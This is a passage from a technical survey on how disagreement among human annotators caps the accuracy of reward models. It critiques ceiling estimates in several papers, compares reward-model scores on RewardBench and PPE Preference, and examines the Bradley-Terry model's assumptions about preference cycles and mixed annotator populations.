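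With few votes the estimate is too optimistic. Suppose five people judge every pair by flipping a coin. The true ceiling is 50%, but five votes always produce a winner:

| Split | Probability | Winning share |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2/32 | 100% |
| 4–1 | 10/32 | 80% |
| 3–2 | 20/32 | 60% |

The average winning share is 68.75%, so labels that contain no information appear to allow an accuracy of almost 69%. The figure is 75% with three coin-flippers and still about 56% with 50.

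The bias is much smaller when annotators have a clear favourite. On 80/20 pairs, five votes give an average winning share of 81.4%, only 1.4 points too high. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that raw vote shares always understate the Bayes error on average, and so overstate the ceiling. As the number of votes m grows, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m for pairs well away from an even split, but only as 1/√m for pairs close to an even split.

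Ushio and colleagues applied their result to CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each, which they reduced to two classes. They showed that the bias was less than 0.3 percentage points, while an earlier formula had allowed for more than 55. Their guarantee is this strong because the images are easy to classify; the best model misclassifies only 0.05% of them. Annotators disagree much more about preference pairs, which usually have three to five votes at most, so the bias can be many times larger.

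Two votes per pair are enough to estimate the agreement rate without bias, so the bounds on the ceiling avoid this problem. More votes can narrow the range. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) considers many coins, each with its own unknown probability p of heads and each tossed t times. Its method uses the tosses to estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power, then combines these to estimate how p is distributed across the coins. The error falls in proportion to 1/t. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) puts the error from using each coin's raw share of heads at about 1/√t, plus a term that shrinks as the number of coins grows. The same methods can estimate a ceiling if pairs are treated as coins and votes as tosses, but with three to five votes per pair, even the faster rate leaves considerable uncertainty.

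Whether a model appears to have reached its accuracy ceiling can depend on how the ceiling is estimated. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tested this on GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments labelled for emotion by about three people each. With emotions grouped into seven classes, raw vote shares gave a ceiling of 74.2%, and a method that corrects for the small number of votes gave 60.9%. The classifier's accuracy was 61.2%, which is 13 points below the first ceiling and slightly above the second.

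Inoshita treats a model that scores above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training, not as evidence of superhuman ability. Inoshita splits each item's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and one to score the model, so that the same votes aren't used for both. The ceiling and the score must also refer to the same kind of label, either a random annotator's or the majority's. Estimates of how much of the classifier's error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

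### A ceiling for graphic design

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a ceiling on accuracy for judgements of AI-generated graphic design. Two groups of five professional designers took part, and each designer compared images from four models on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

Zhu and colleagues used these votes to calculate what they call a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%. A small neural network they trained on the designers' choices agreed with the majority of five on 61.1% of validation pairs. They concluded that the model was about 13 points below the ceiling and had substantial room to improve.

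However, the 74.1% is the average winning vote share, so it has the bias described above. Designers flipping coins would have scored 68.75%. (One of the paper's tables lists the coin-flip average as 62.5%, but the probabilities in its appendix give 68.75%.) A second ceiling of 76.7% has the same flaw. It assumes that a perfect model would get every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs, but coin-flippers also produce 5–0 and 4–1 splits, so the formula again gives them 68.75%.

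Zhu and colleagues describe the first ceiling as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the winning share includes the designer's own vote. Leaving it out makes a large difference on 3–2 pairs, because each of the three designers on the winning side then faces a 2–2 tie, and each of the two on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority against them. Counting each tie as half a match, a designer would match the majority of the others on 60.2% of all pairs, close to the model's 61.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because a majority of five is slightly more predictable than a majority of four. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) handles the same problem by reporting two limits, one with the participant's own answers and one without them.

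The vote counts do contain enough information for a better estimate. They imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, which puts the ceiling for predicting one random designer at no more than 69.5%. The share of 3–2 splits narrows this further, because a pair produces one with probability 10p²(1 − p)², and that shows how unevenly disagreement is spread. Two hypothetical populations of designers mark the extremes that fit all the counts:

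| Population | Ceiling for one random designer | Ceiling for the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 47% of pairs split 79/21, the rest evenly | 63% | 70% |
| 4% of pairs unanimous, the rest split 67/33 | 69% | 81% |

Zhu and colleagues score their model against the majority vote of five designers, so the ceiling on its accuracy is between 70% and 81%. Their 74.1% falls within this range largely by coincidence, because they meant it to measure something else. The model has roughly 9 to 20 points left to gain. These figures assume the designers' votes are independent draws from a larger population and ignore sampling error, so the true range is somewhat wider.

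### A noise adjustment for travel plans

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, used a model of annotator error to adjust a measured accuracy. They asked 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair. Each expert could choose either itinerary or say that neither was good enough, and two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time. The researchers' automated scoring system matched the experts' majority choice on 60.29% of pairs.

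The adjustment assumes that every pair has one true answer, which each expert finds with the same probability r. When experts miss it, they are equally likely to give either of the other two answers. Two experts then agree with probability:

A = r² + (1 − r)²/2

Setting A to 0.7169 gives r = 0.839. Under the same assumptions, a system that agrees with an expert 60.29% of the time finds the true answer 68.9% of the time. Qu and colleagues divide 68.9% by 83.9% and report that the system reaches about 82.1% of the human reliability ceiling.

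Assuming the same r for every pair gives the highest possible ceiling. With two possible answers, the formula for r is the same as the upper bound on the ceiling, and with three it matches Cover and Hart's bound. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and guessing on others, the ceiling for predicting one expert could be as low as 71.7%.

Qu and colleagues check their model by predicting how often all three experts agree. They predict 59.4%, and the observed rate is 59.0%. This match is weak support because almost any model would pass the check. If n is the share of pairs on which the three experts give three different answers, all three agree with probability (3A − 1 + n)/2. With A at 0.7169, that is 57.5% when n is zero and 59.0% when n is 3%. The check therefore tests only how often the experts gave three different answers. It can't show whether some pairs were more contested than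 others, and the ceiling depends on that.

The calculation also mistakenly treats the 60.29% as agreement with one expert, when it is accuracy against the majority of three. Under the paper's assumptions, a majority label, where one exists, would be right about 96% of the time, so there is much less noise to correct for. Repeating the adjustment with that figure gives about 62%, not 68.9%.

A typical expert finds the assumed true answer 83.9% of the time. A perfect system would find it every time and score 119% on the paper's scale, so 83.9% is not a ceiling for the adjusted figure either. The 82.1% ratio compares the system with an individual expert. Even the unadjusted accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 53.4% to 66.7% when the researchers resampled their pairs.

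## How close do reward models come to the cap, and can it be raised?

On the few datasets with published figures for both reward-model accuracy and agreement between people, a reward model predicts a person's choice about as well as another person would, and sometimes better. Most of these models still seem to fall several percentage points short of the cap.

The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained for InstructGPT matched a labeler's choice almost exactly as often as another labeler did. Their accuracy was at most 11 points below the ceiling and may have been very close to it. Accuracy was about 3 points lower on the held-out group of labelers, so a small part of what the models had learned was specific to the labelers who supplied the training data.

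Stiennon and colleagues published a more informative comparison in 2020. They measured how often two labelers agreed, and also how often the vote of at least three labelers matched the choice of a labeler outside the group. Like a reward model, the group has no information about whose choice it is predicting, so the ceiling on reward-model accuracy can't be lower than the group's score. The last column of the table gives the upper bound that follows from the agreement rate.

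| Pairs | Two people agree | Group vote matches another person | Reward model matches a person | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT prompts | 72.6% | – | 72.4% | 83.6% |
| Reddit summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| Reddit summaries by a 6.7-billion-parameter model | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| Reddit summaries after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 72.8% |
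| News summaries | 66.9% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 79.1% |
| Chatbot responses, judged on helpfulness | 69.0% | – | 78.1% | 80.8% |
| Chatbot responses, judged on safety | 66.5% | – | 74.5% | 78.7% |

For summaries by the smaller model, the ceiling is between 74.4% and 80.5%, so the reward model is roughly 4 to 10 points below it. The group votes in the next three rows are less precise, with standard errors of about 3 to 8 points. Agreement was lowest on summaries from the model trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps because its summaries resembled each other more, in which case the ceiling falls as the policy improves.

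The labels in the last two rows come from crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately. Both reward models beat the agreement rate by 8 or 9 points and come within about 4 points of the highest possible ceiling. The comparison is rough because the test labels may have passed quality checks that the labels behind the agreement rates did not.

### How a model can beat the agreement rate

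A reward model can match labels more often than two annotators agree with each other, because it learns from many people's judgments while each annotator gives only their own. Suppose a hundred training pairs differ mainly in whether the summary includes the question at the end of a Reddit post, and 80 of the labels favour the summary that includes it. The model minimises its loss by scoring such summaries higher, so it learns the majority preference even though each pair has only one label. On new pairs of this kind, it matches 80% of labels, which is the cap, while two annotators agree only 68% of the time.

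OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on summaries by the smaller model, while the reward model agreed with them 78.0% of the time. Both figures have a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The labelers' group vote agreed with the researchers 84.4% of the time.

The same averaging makes reward models tolerant of noise in their training labels. If a random fraction f of the labels is flipped, the share favouring the first response changes from p to:

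1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2)

If 80% of annotators prefer one response, flipping 30% of the labels at random lowers its share to 62%, so it remains the favourite but is harder to detect. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four models on each. The models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, and 13 of the 16 kept more than 90%. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most did not cross it.

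Flipping test labels lowers measured accuracy much more than flipping training labels. A model with 72% accuracy would drop to 59% if 30% of the test labels were flipped, however well it had learned. Cleaner training data can therefore bring a model closer to the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling, which depends on the test labels.

### Why some benchmarks report scores above 90%

Reward models score above 90% on benchmarks whose builders choose or check the pairs so that one response is right. Almost everyone who understood such a pair would choose the same response, so the cap on accuracy for these benchmarks is close to 100%.

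Stiennon and colleagues' reward model matched labelers on about 70% of ordinary pairs of Reddit summaries. But when the researchers altered a summary by swapping who did what, the same model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

Two kinds of benchmark are now in common use. RewardBench 2 is a curated set of 1,865 cases covering factual accuracy, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Outside the ties subset, each case has one correct response and three rejected ones. PPE Preference contains 16,038 pairs, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer.

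In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared their reward models with earlier ones on both, and on the original RewardBench, which is also curated.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4% | 76.7% | 52.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 86.7% | 64.9% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 70.6% |
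| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8% | 86.5% | 79.8% |

The two older top-ranked reward models score about 95% on RewardBench but 52% to 64% on human votes. GPT-4o scores lower than both on RewardBench's curated pairs but higher on the votes. A high score on curated pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what people will choose.

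RewardBench 2 scores look low partly because the model must pick the correct response out of four, so guessing would score only 25%. Excluding ties, the best Skywork model averages 87.1%. In each miss, between one and three rejected responses outscored the correct one, so the model ranks between 87% and 96% of the underlying pairs correctly. Its weakest subset is precise instruction following, at 67.8%. Anyone can check whether a response follows an instruction, so that score comes from the model's mistakes rather than annotator disagreement.

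PPE Preference is the better test of the cap, and the scores show how easily a plateau can pass for one. The best of the earlier Bradley-Terry models in Liu and colleagues' comparison scored 64.2%, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. It would have been easy to conclude that human disagreement allowed nothing better, but the best Skywork model then scored 79.8%. (These are 2025 results, and newer models may have passed them.)

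The gap between 79.8% and the ceiling is unknown, because each visitor to Chatbot Arena votes on answers to their own question and nobody else votes on the same pair. If the ceiling is at least 79.8%, the bounds on agreement imply that two people who might have sent the same prompt would agree at least 68% of the time. If they agreed 81% of the time, as the mostly graduate-student judges in the MT-Bench study did, the ceiling would be between 81% and 89%, and the model would be 1 to 10 points below it.

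That estimate depends on the model not having seen the test pairs. Liu and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with benchmark prompts, and a stricter second check found no real contamination. The model's lead may not carry over to other material, however. On *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling dialogues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.1% on pairs and the Qwen3-8B version scores 83.7%, even though the Qwen3-8B version trails by almost 7 points on PPE Preference.

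The right answer in a curated pair can also depend on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) builds its pairs around individual users' criteria. It reports near-perfect oracle accuracy, but Gemini-3-Flash, the best frontier model it tested, scores below 76% in every domain.

### More votes per pair

Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the most common label from three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time.

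If the researcher is treated as one more labeler, the size of the gain indicates how the disagreement was spread across pairs. If every pair were equally contested, 72% agreement would mean that each pair splits 83/17, and a majority vote of three would match a fourth person 78% of the time. If every pair were instead either unanimous or evenly split, voting would not help and agreement would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the first case, so most of the contested pairs probably had one option that most labelers preferred but that single labels often missed.

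Majority voting among annotators raises the cap by removing two sources of disagreement. Slips and guesses tend to cancel out, while minority tastes are outvoted.

Extra votes per pair are probably not the best use of a training-data budget. With three votes per pair, the same budget covers only a third as many pairs. Stiennon and colleagues, who usually collected one label per pair, found that doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, so cutting it to a third would lower accuracy by roughly 1.7 points. Since reward models tolerate noisy training labels, repeated votes are more valuable in the test set, where they also let researchers estimate the cap.

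### Narrower questions

Annotators agree more often when they judge one quality at a time. Crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference between chatbot responses agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The highest possible ceiling on reward-model accuracy therefore rises from 74% to 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety.

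Some of this gain probably comes from removing confusion. When researchers inspected a sample of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones. To give an overall preference, annotators must also decide how much each quality matters. If one response explains how to pick a lock and the other declines, two people may agree that the first is more helpful and the second is safer, yet disagree about which is better overall.

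Asking about helpfulness and harm separately doesn't resolve annotators' disagreement about how to weigh them, so the developers have to decide. In this project, they trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit they set, which replaced each annotator's own view of the trade-off. The higher ceilings apply only to the separate questions, and predicting someone's overall preference is as hard as before.

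### Leaving out contested pairs

Removing contested pairs from the training set, rather than the test set, can show whether their labels are mostly noise. Early results suggest that these labels are not mostly noise.

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering labels generally made their reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Removing the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. This may be because filtering left less data.

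Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ruled that out by keeping the size fixed. They drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from Stiennon and colleagues' data: the pairs with the most agreement, the pairs with the least, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. The spread produced the most accurate reward model on a random test set, and the low-agreement pairs produced by far the least accurate.

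Gooding and Mansoor suggest that pairs with high agreement often differ in obvious ways and teach the model only superficial lessons. They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical order. The model trained on high-agreement pairs did better than the model trained on the spread on factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35), but worse on relevance (0.51 against 0.74) and coherence (0.35 against 0.54). Filtering therefore changed both which qualities the reward model rewarded and how noisy its labels were.

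A later result is more favourable to filtering. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open preference datasets with a separate reward model, FsfairX. In four of them, FsfairX scored the labelled winner higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They combined the datasets and removed pairs with low-quality prompts or doubtful labels, which left a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset. Language models trained on this mixture with direct preference optimization did better on key benchmarks.

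This doesn't show that the removed labels were wrong. FsfairX matches only 63.1% of the human votes in PPE Preference in Liu and colleagues' comparison, so its disagreement with a label is weak evidence of a mistake. The new mixture also changed the balance of tasks and the quality of the prompts. Djuhera and colleagues tested the trained language models mostly on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, not on how well a reward model predicts people's preferences.

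### Guided curation

Developers can also correct doubtful labels instead of deleting them. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public preference pairs, most containing text generated by language models, and kept 26 million after curation. For a small part of the data, human annotators checked each pair using a written guideline that listed the qualities of a good response. The annotators could search the web, run code and consult language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and reward models helped filter the rest.

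An experiment on the first round of curation separates the effect of the guidelines from that of the tools. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks.

| What human annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| A guideline and list of desired qualities as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

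Most of the gain came with the full protocol, which suggests that many of the original labels were factual errors, since a web search can help show that a response is false but not whether it should be shorter. Most of the data suits this kind of checking. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of it, and about three quarters of the pairs are automatically labeled objective.

The guidelines have a different effect because they set one standard for all annotators. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this improves consistency but may miss minority preferences. If half of all users want a brief answer and the guideline requires detail, the guideline will make the labels agree without making them more accurate.

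The PPE Preference score is the best evidence that the curation did more than make the labels fit the researchers' guidelines, because website visitors who had never seen those guidelines cast the votes in that test. The score rose further, from 77.3% to 79.8%, when the researchers added discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Reversing purely random labels would not make them more useful, so many of the discarded labels were probably wrong by most users' standards. Liu and colleagues did not check the reversed pairs in detail, and they warn that some may be noisy or unrepresentative. Because the test labels never changed, the curation and label reversal brought the model closer to the ceiling but did not raise it.

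### AI annotators

Language models agree with each other much more often than people do. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students and six language models judge the same 300 pairs of Chinese responses. The students agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time, and the models 90% to 96% of the time. The models' agreement averaged 92.7%, so the accuracy ceiling for a reward model that predicts one AI annotator's label would be at least that high.

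Part of this consistency is a real reduction in noise. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the scores to cancel any bias towards the first or second response. Language models also don't get tired after judging many pairs.

But the models' shared judgement was closer to some students' preferences than to others'. The six models agreed on average with the second student 87% of the time, the third 83% and the first 78%. If AI labels replaced the students' labels, the first student's preferences would be represented least. That student may have been careless or may have had different tastes, and we can't tell which from one round of labels. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that the student was careless, because models trained on similar text can share the same biases.

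More consistent labels also don't guarantee a better reward model. When Liu and colleagues used language models to curate their data without human-checked examples, the average benchmark score rose by only 0.1 points. Adding similar human-checked pairs to the prompt raised it by another 0.9 points.

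## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about annotators?

The accuracy ceiling applies to every reward model that ignores which annotator is judging. A Bradley-Terry reward model is limited further because it can represent only some patterns of disagreement. A group of annotators can produce other patterns even if each annotator is perfectly consistent.

### One utility plus random error

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a random utility model of how people choose. Every response has a fixed utility r. Each time annotators judge a response, they perceive its utility plus a random error, and they pick the response with the higher perceived utility. The errors are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

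To find the probability that A wins, take each value x that A's perceived utility could have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B's perceived utility is below x, and add up the results:

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ e^(−(x − r(A))) · exp(−e^(−(x − r(A)))) · exp(−e^(−(x − r(B)))) dx

Substituting t = e^(−x) gives an integral with a simple solution:

e^r(A) · ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(e^r(A) + e^r(B))) dt = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

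An annotator chooses A over B whenever B's error minus A's error is less than A's reward minus B's reward. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of equal scale follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing A is a logistic function of the difference in rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Nothing in the formula depends on who is judging, so all annotators share the same utilities. The errors also have the same scale on every pair. A margin of 2 normally means that 88% of judgements favour the better response. If people found a certain pair twice as hard to judge, so that the errors were twice as large, the figure would be 73%, and the model would record a margin of 1. A small margin can therefore mean that two responses are similar or that people judge them unreliably. (Some distributional reward models try to learn the size of the errors separately.)

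The formula also determines how preferences combine. The log-odds of preferring A to B are r(A) − r(B), so log-odds add along a chain and odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives an equivalent condition: for any three responses, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. This rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because all three log-odds would be positive.

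Like the Bradley-Terry model, Louis Thurstone's 1927 model assumes one shared utility, but it uses normally distributed errors. The two models make nearly the same predictions for typical preference shares. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 84%. Their predictions differ substantially only at the extremes. If both shares are 99%, C should beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 600,000 under Thurstone's model.

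### Errors or a sample of people

The random errors can be stable differences between annotators rather than mistakes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula for annotators who always make the same choice on a given pair. Each response again has a fixed utility, but each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. If the biases are independent Gumbel draws of equal scale, the share of annotators who prefer each response follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

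The formula can therefore describe differences in taste as well as mistakes. But it assumes that the biases are independent, so that knowing an annotator's bias towards one response doesn't help predict their bias towards another. This is restrictive, because anyone with a general taste for short answers violates it. When both responses are short, that taste cancels out and annotators mostly agree. When one is short and the other long, differences in that taste make annotators disagree more, so the spread of opinion varies between pairs. Such violations are probably common, since verbosity was the most frequent cause of disagreement in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 annotations.

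### When half the annotators are indifferent

Suppose half of a population has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for responses a, b and c, and the other half is indifferent and chooses at random. Each half follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the whole population does not.

| Comparison | Annotators with a preference | Indifferent annotators | Whole population | Bradley-Terry fitted to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
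| a over b | 88% | 50% | 69% | 65% |
| b over c | 88% | 50% | 69% | 65% |
| a over c | 98% | 50% | 74% | 78% |

The formula predicts from the first two population shares that 83% of people will prefer a to c, but the true share is 74%. A model trained on equal numbers of all three pairs would spread the error across them and get each probability wrong by about 4 points, as the last column shows.

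Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove in general that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. The share of the population that prefers one response is an average of logistic curves, which is not itself a logistic curve. In this example, half the annotators are indifferent, so the share who prefer the better response stays below 75% however much better it is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 69% preference at each of five steps would imply a 98% preference across all five.

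Label noise can cause the same failure. If everyone had utilities of 4, 2 and 0 but guessed half the time, the population shares would be identical to those in the table. The misfit therefore shows that some assumption of the model is wrong, but we can't tell which one from the shares alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

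The fitted model in this example still ranks a above b and b above c. In other mixed populations, the learned order can change, as discussed in the next section.

### What a ban on cycles costs

Cycles are a more serious problem, because no set of scores can reproduce them. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that judged each pair separately could choose the majority's favourite every time and match 66.7% of labels. A single ranking can match the majority preference on only two of the three pairs, so it matches at most (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3, or 55.6%, of labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of the three pairs would do worse, because the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

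The 11-point loss is the largest possible for three responses if every annotator has a consistent ranking. Such an annotator can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences in a cycle, so the weakest majority cannot exceed two thirds. With majorities of 55%, the loss would be 3.3 points.

One person can also have cyclic preferences. An annotator might compare responses on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and choose whichever is better on two of the three. If the responses rank A-B-C on accuracy, B-C-A on brevity and C-A-B on warmth, this annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) models this by having several random utility models vote on each pair, and shows that three dimensions are enough to produce cycles of any length and strength.

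### How common are cycles?

Direct evidence about cyclic preferences in people is scarce. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work showing that human preferences can be cyclic, but notes that there is no curated dataset of such preferences.

Ordinary preference data would rarely reveal a cycle. Sun and colleagues point out that each response usually appears in only one comparison, while a cycle takes at least three comparisons among the same responses. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Even a very large dataset may not help. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but one of its main sources infers preferences from the scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which cannot produce cycles because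 each comment has a single score.

The published rates of cycles come from AI judges. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements of three answers, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. They excluded cases in which the first two verdicts already ruled out a cycle, so a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle half the time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), the rate for Llama-3-8B was 10.8%. These models are now old, and their rates may not resemble those of people.

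Observed cycles are also weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because random errors produce them too. Suppose annotators follow the model exactly, with 69% preferring A to B, 69% preferring B to C and 83% preferring A to C. If a different annotator labels each pair, 16% of triples will be cyclic. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses cycles to find unreliable AI judgements. It assumes that most cycles come from random errors, and acknowledges that it may discard valid preferences when they don't.

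Repeated labels could distinguish between the two explanations. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, because the log-odds around the cycle sum to zero. In the population of three equal groups, the cycle A-over-B, B-over-C, C-over-A would appear eight times as often as its reverse. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a more general method, the Hodge decomposition, which splits pairwise comparisons into a part that fits one ranking and a part made up of cycles. The comparisons can have a cyclic part even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle, as in the half-indifferent population.

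*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that some reward model can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. Even if each of those cycles reduced accuracy by the maximum possible amount, the average loss would be about 0.7 percentage points. Real populations are not random divisions, however, so 6% is only a reference point.

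Liu and colleagues also proved that a cycle in a panel's majority votes becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each panel member draws a ranking at random, with the Bradley-Terry formula giving the chance that one response is ranked above another. When utilities differ, the cycles therefore come from polling a limited number of people, and a large enough panel would have no cycles among any fixed set of such responses. The theorem gives reason to expect cycles when small panels judge many similar responses, but it does not show that populations have cyclic preferences.

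### Models that allow cycles

The most flexible alternative is a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will prefer. It can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs, but comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 predictions instead of 64 scores, and the prediction may change when the order of the two responses is reversed.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector v instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring A to B are:

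v₁(A) · v₂(B) − v₂(A) · v₁(B)

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the order of presentation makes no difference. If the vectors are points on a circle, A beats every response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so three evenly spaced points form a cycle. If v₂ is 1 for every response, the expression becomes v₁(A) − v₁(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on preference cycles they built from a dataset that rates responses on several criteria, using a different criterion to pick the winner of each pair. Their model predicted 100% of these preferences, compared with 50.0% to 62.9% for Bradley-Terry reward models. A single ranking could have predicted at most 66.7%. The experiment confirms that the model can learn cycles, but it provides no evidence that annotators have cyclic preferences, because the researchers created the cycles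 themselves.

Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. Zhang and colleagues' approach raised the RewardBench score from 74.85% to 82.29% with Gemma-2B as the base model, and from 90.56% to 91.90% with Llama-3.1-8B. RewardBench pairs have one intended winner, so cycles probably don't explain the gain. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2, where most of the advantage disappeared. With Llama, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 70.10% and the best vector model 70.08%.

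Huang and colleagues also identified a flaw in the vector model. A response that is better than every member of a cycle cannot be placed on the circle, because three evenly spaced points never fit within half a turn. Adding dimensions helps, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single response. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the vector term, so that a good enough response can beat all the others. It averaged 70.95% with Llama. They emphasise the hybrid's results on prompts with several equally correct answers, where it scored 74.51% against 73.53%, but one extra success in 102 cases would produce that difference.

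Another option is to use several rankings instead of one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a mixture model to recover the separate orderings behind language models' own choices, which can look cyclic when pooled. So far, none of this work shows that allowing cycles makes a reward model much better at predicting people's choices.

### Is the right order enough?

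Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can get the probabilities wrong and still pick the best response, as long as it has order consistency, meaning that it ranks responses as the true utility does. Doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. They therefore treat the Bradley-Terry formula as optional. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

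They replace the logistic curve with the weaker assumption that annotators choose the better response at least half the time, and more often as the difference in utility grows. The half-indifferent population satisfies this, choosing the better of two neighbouring responses 69% of the time and a over c 74% of the time. Under this assumption, the ranking that matches the most labels is correct, given enough data.

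The formal guarantee is much weaker than this reasoning suggests. It applies only to models that agree with more than 85% of labels, while the ceiling for InstructGPT's data was at most 83.6%. Even for a model that agreed with 99% of labels, the theorem's overall bound would guarantee the right order on at most 60% of pairs. The defence also assumes that a true order exists, but there is none for the three groups whose preferences form a cycle.

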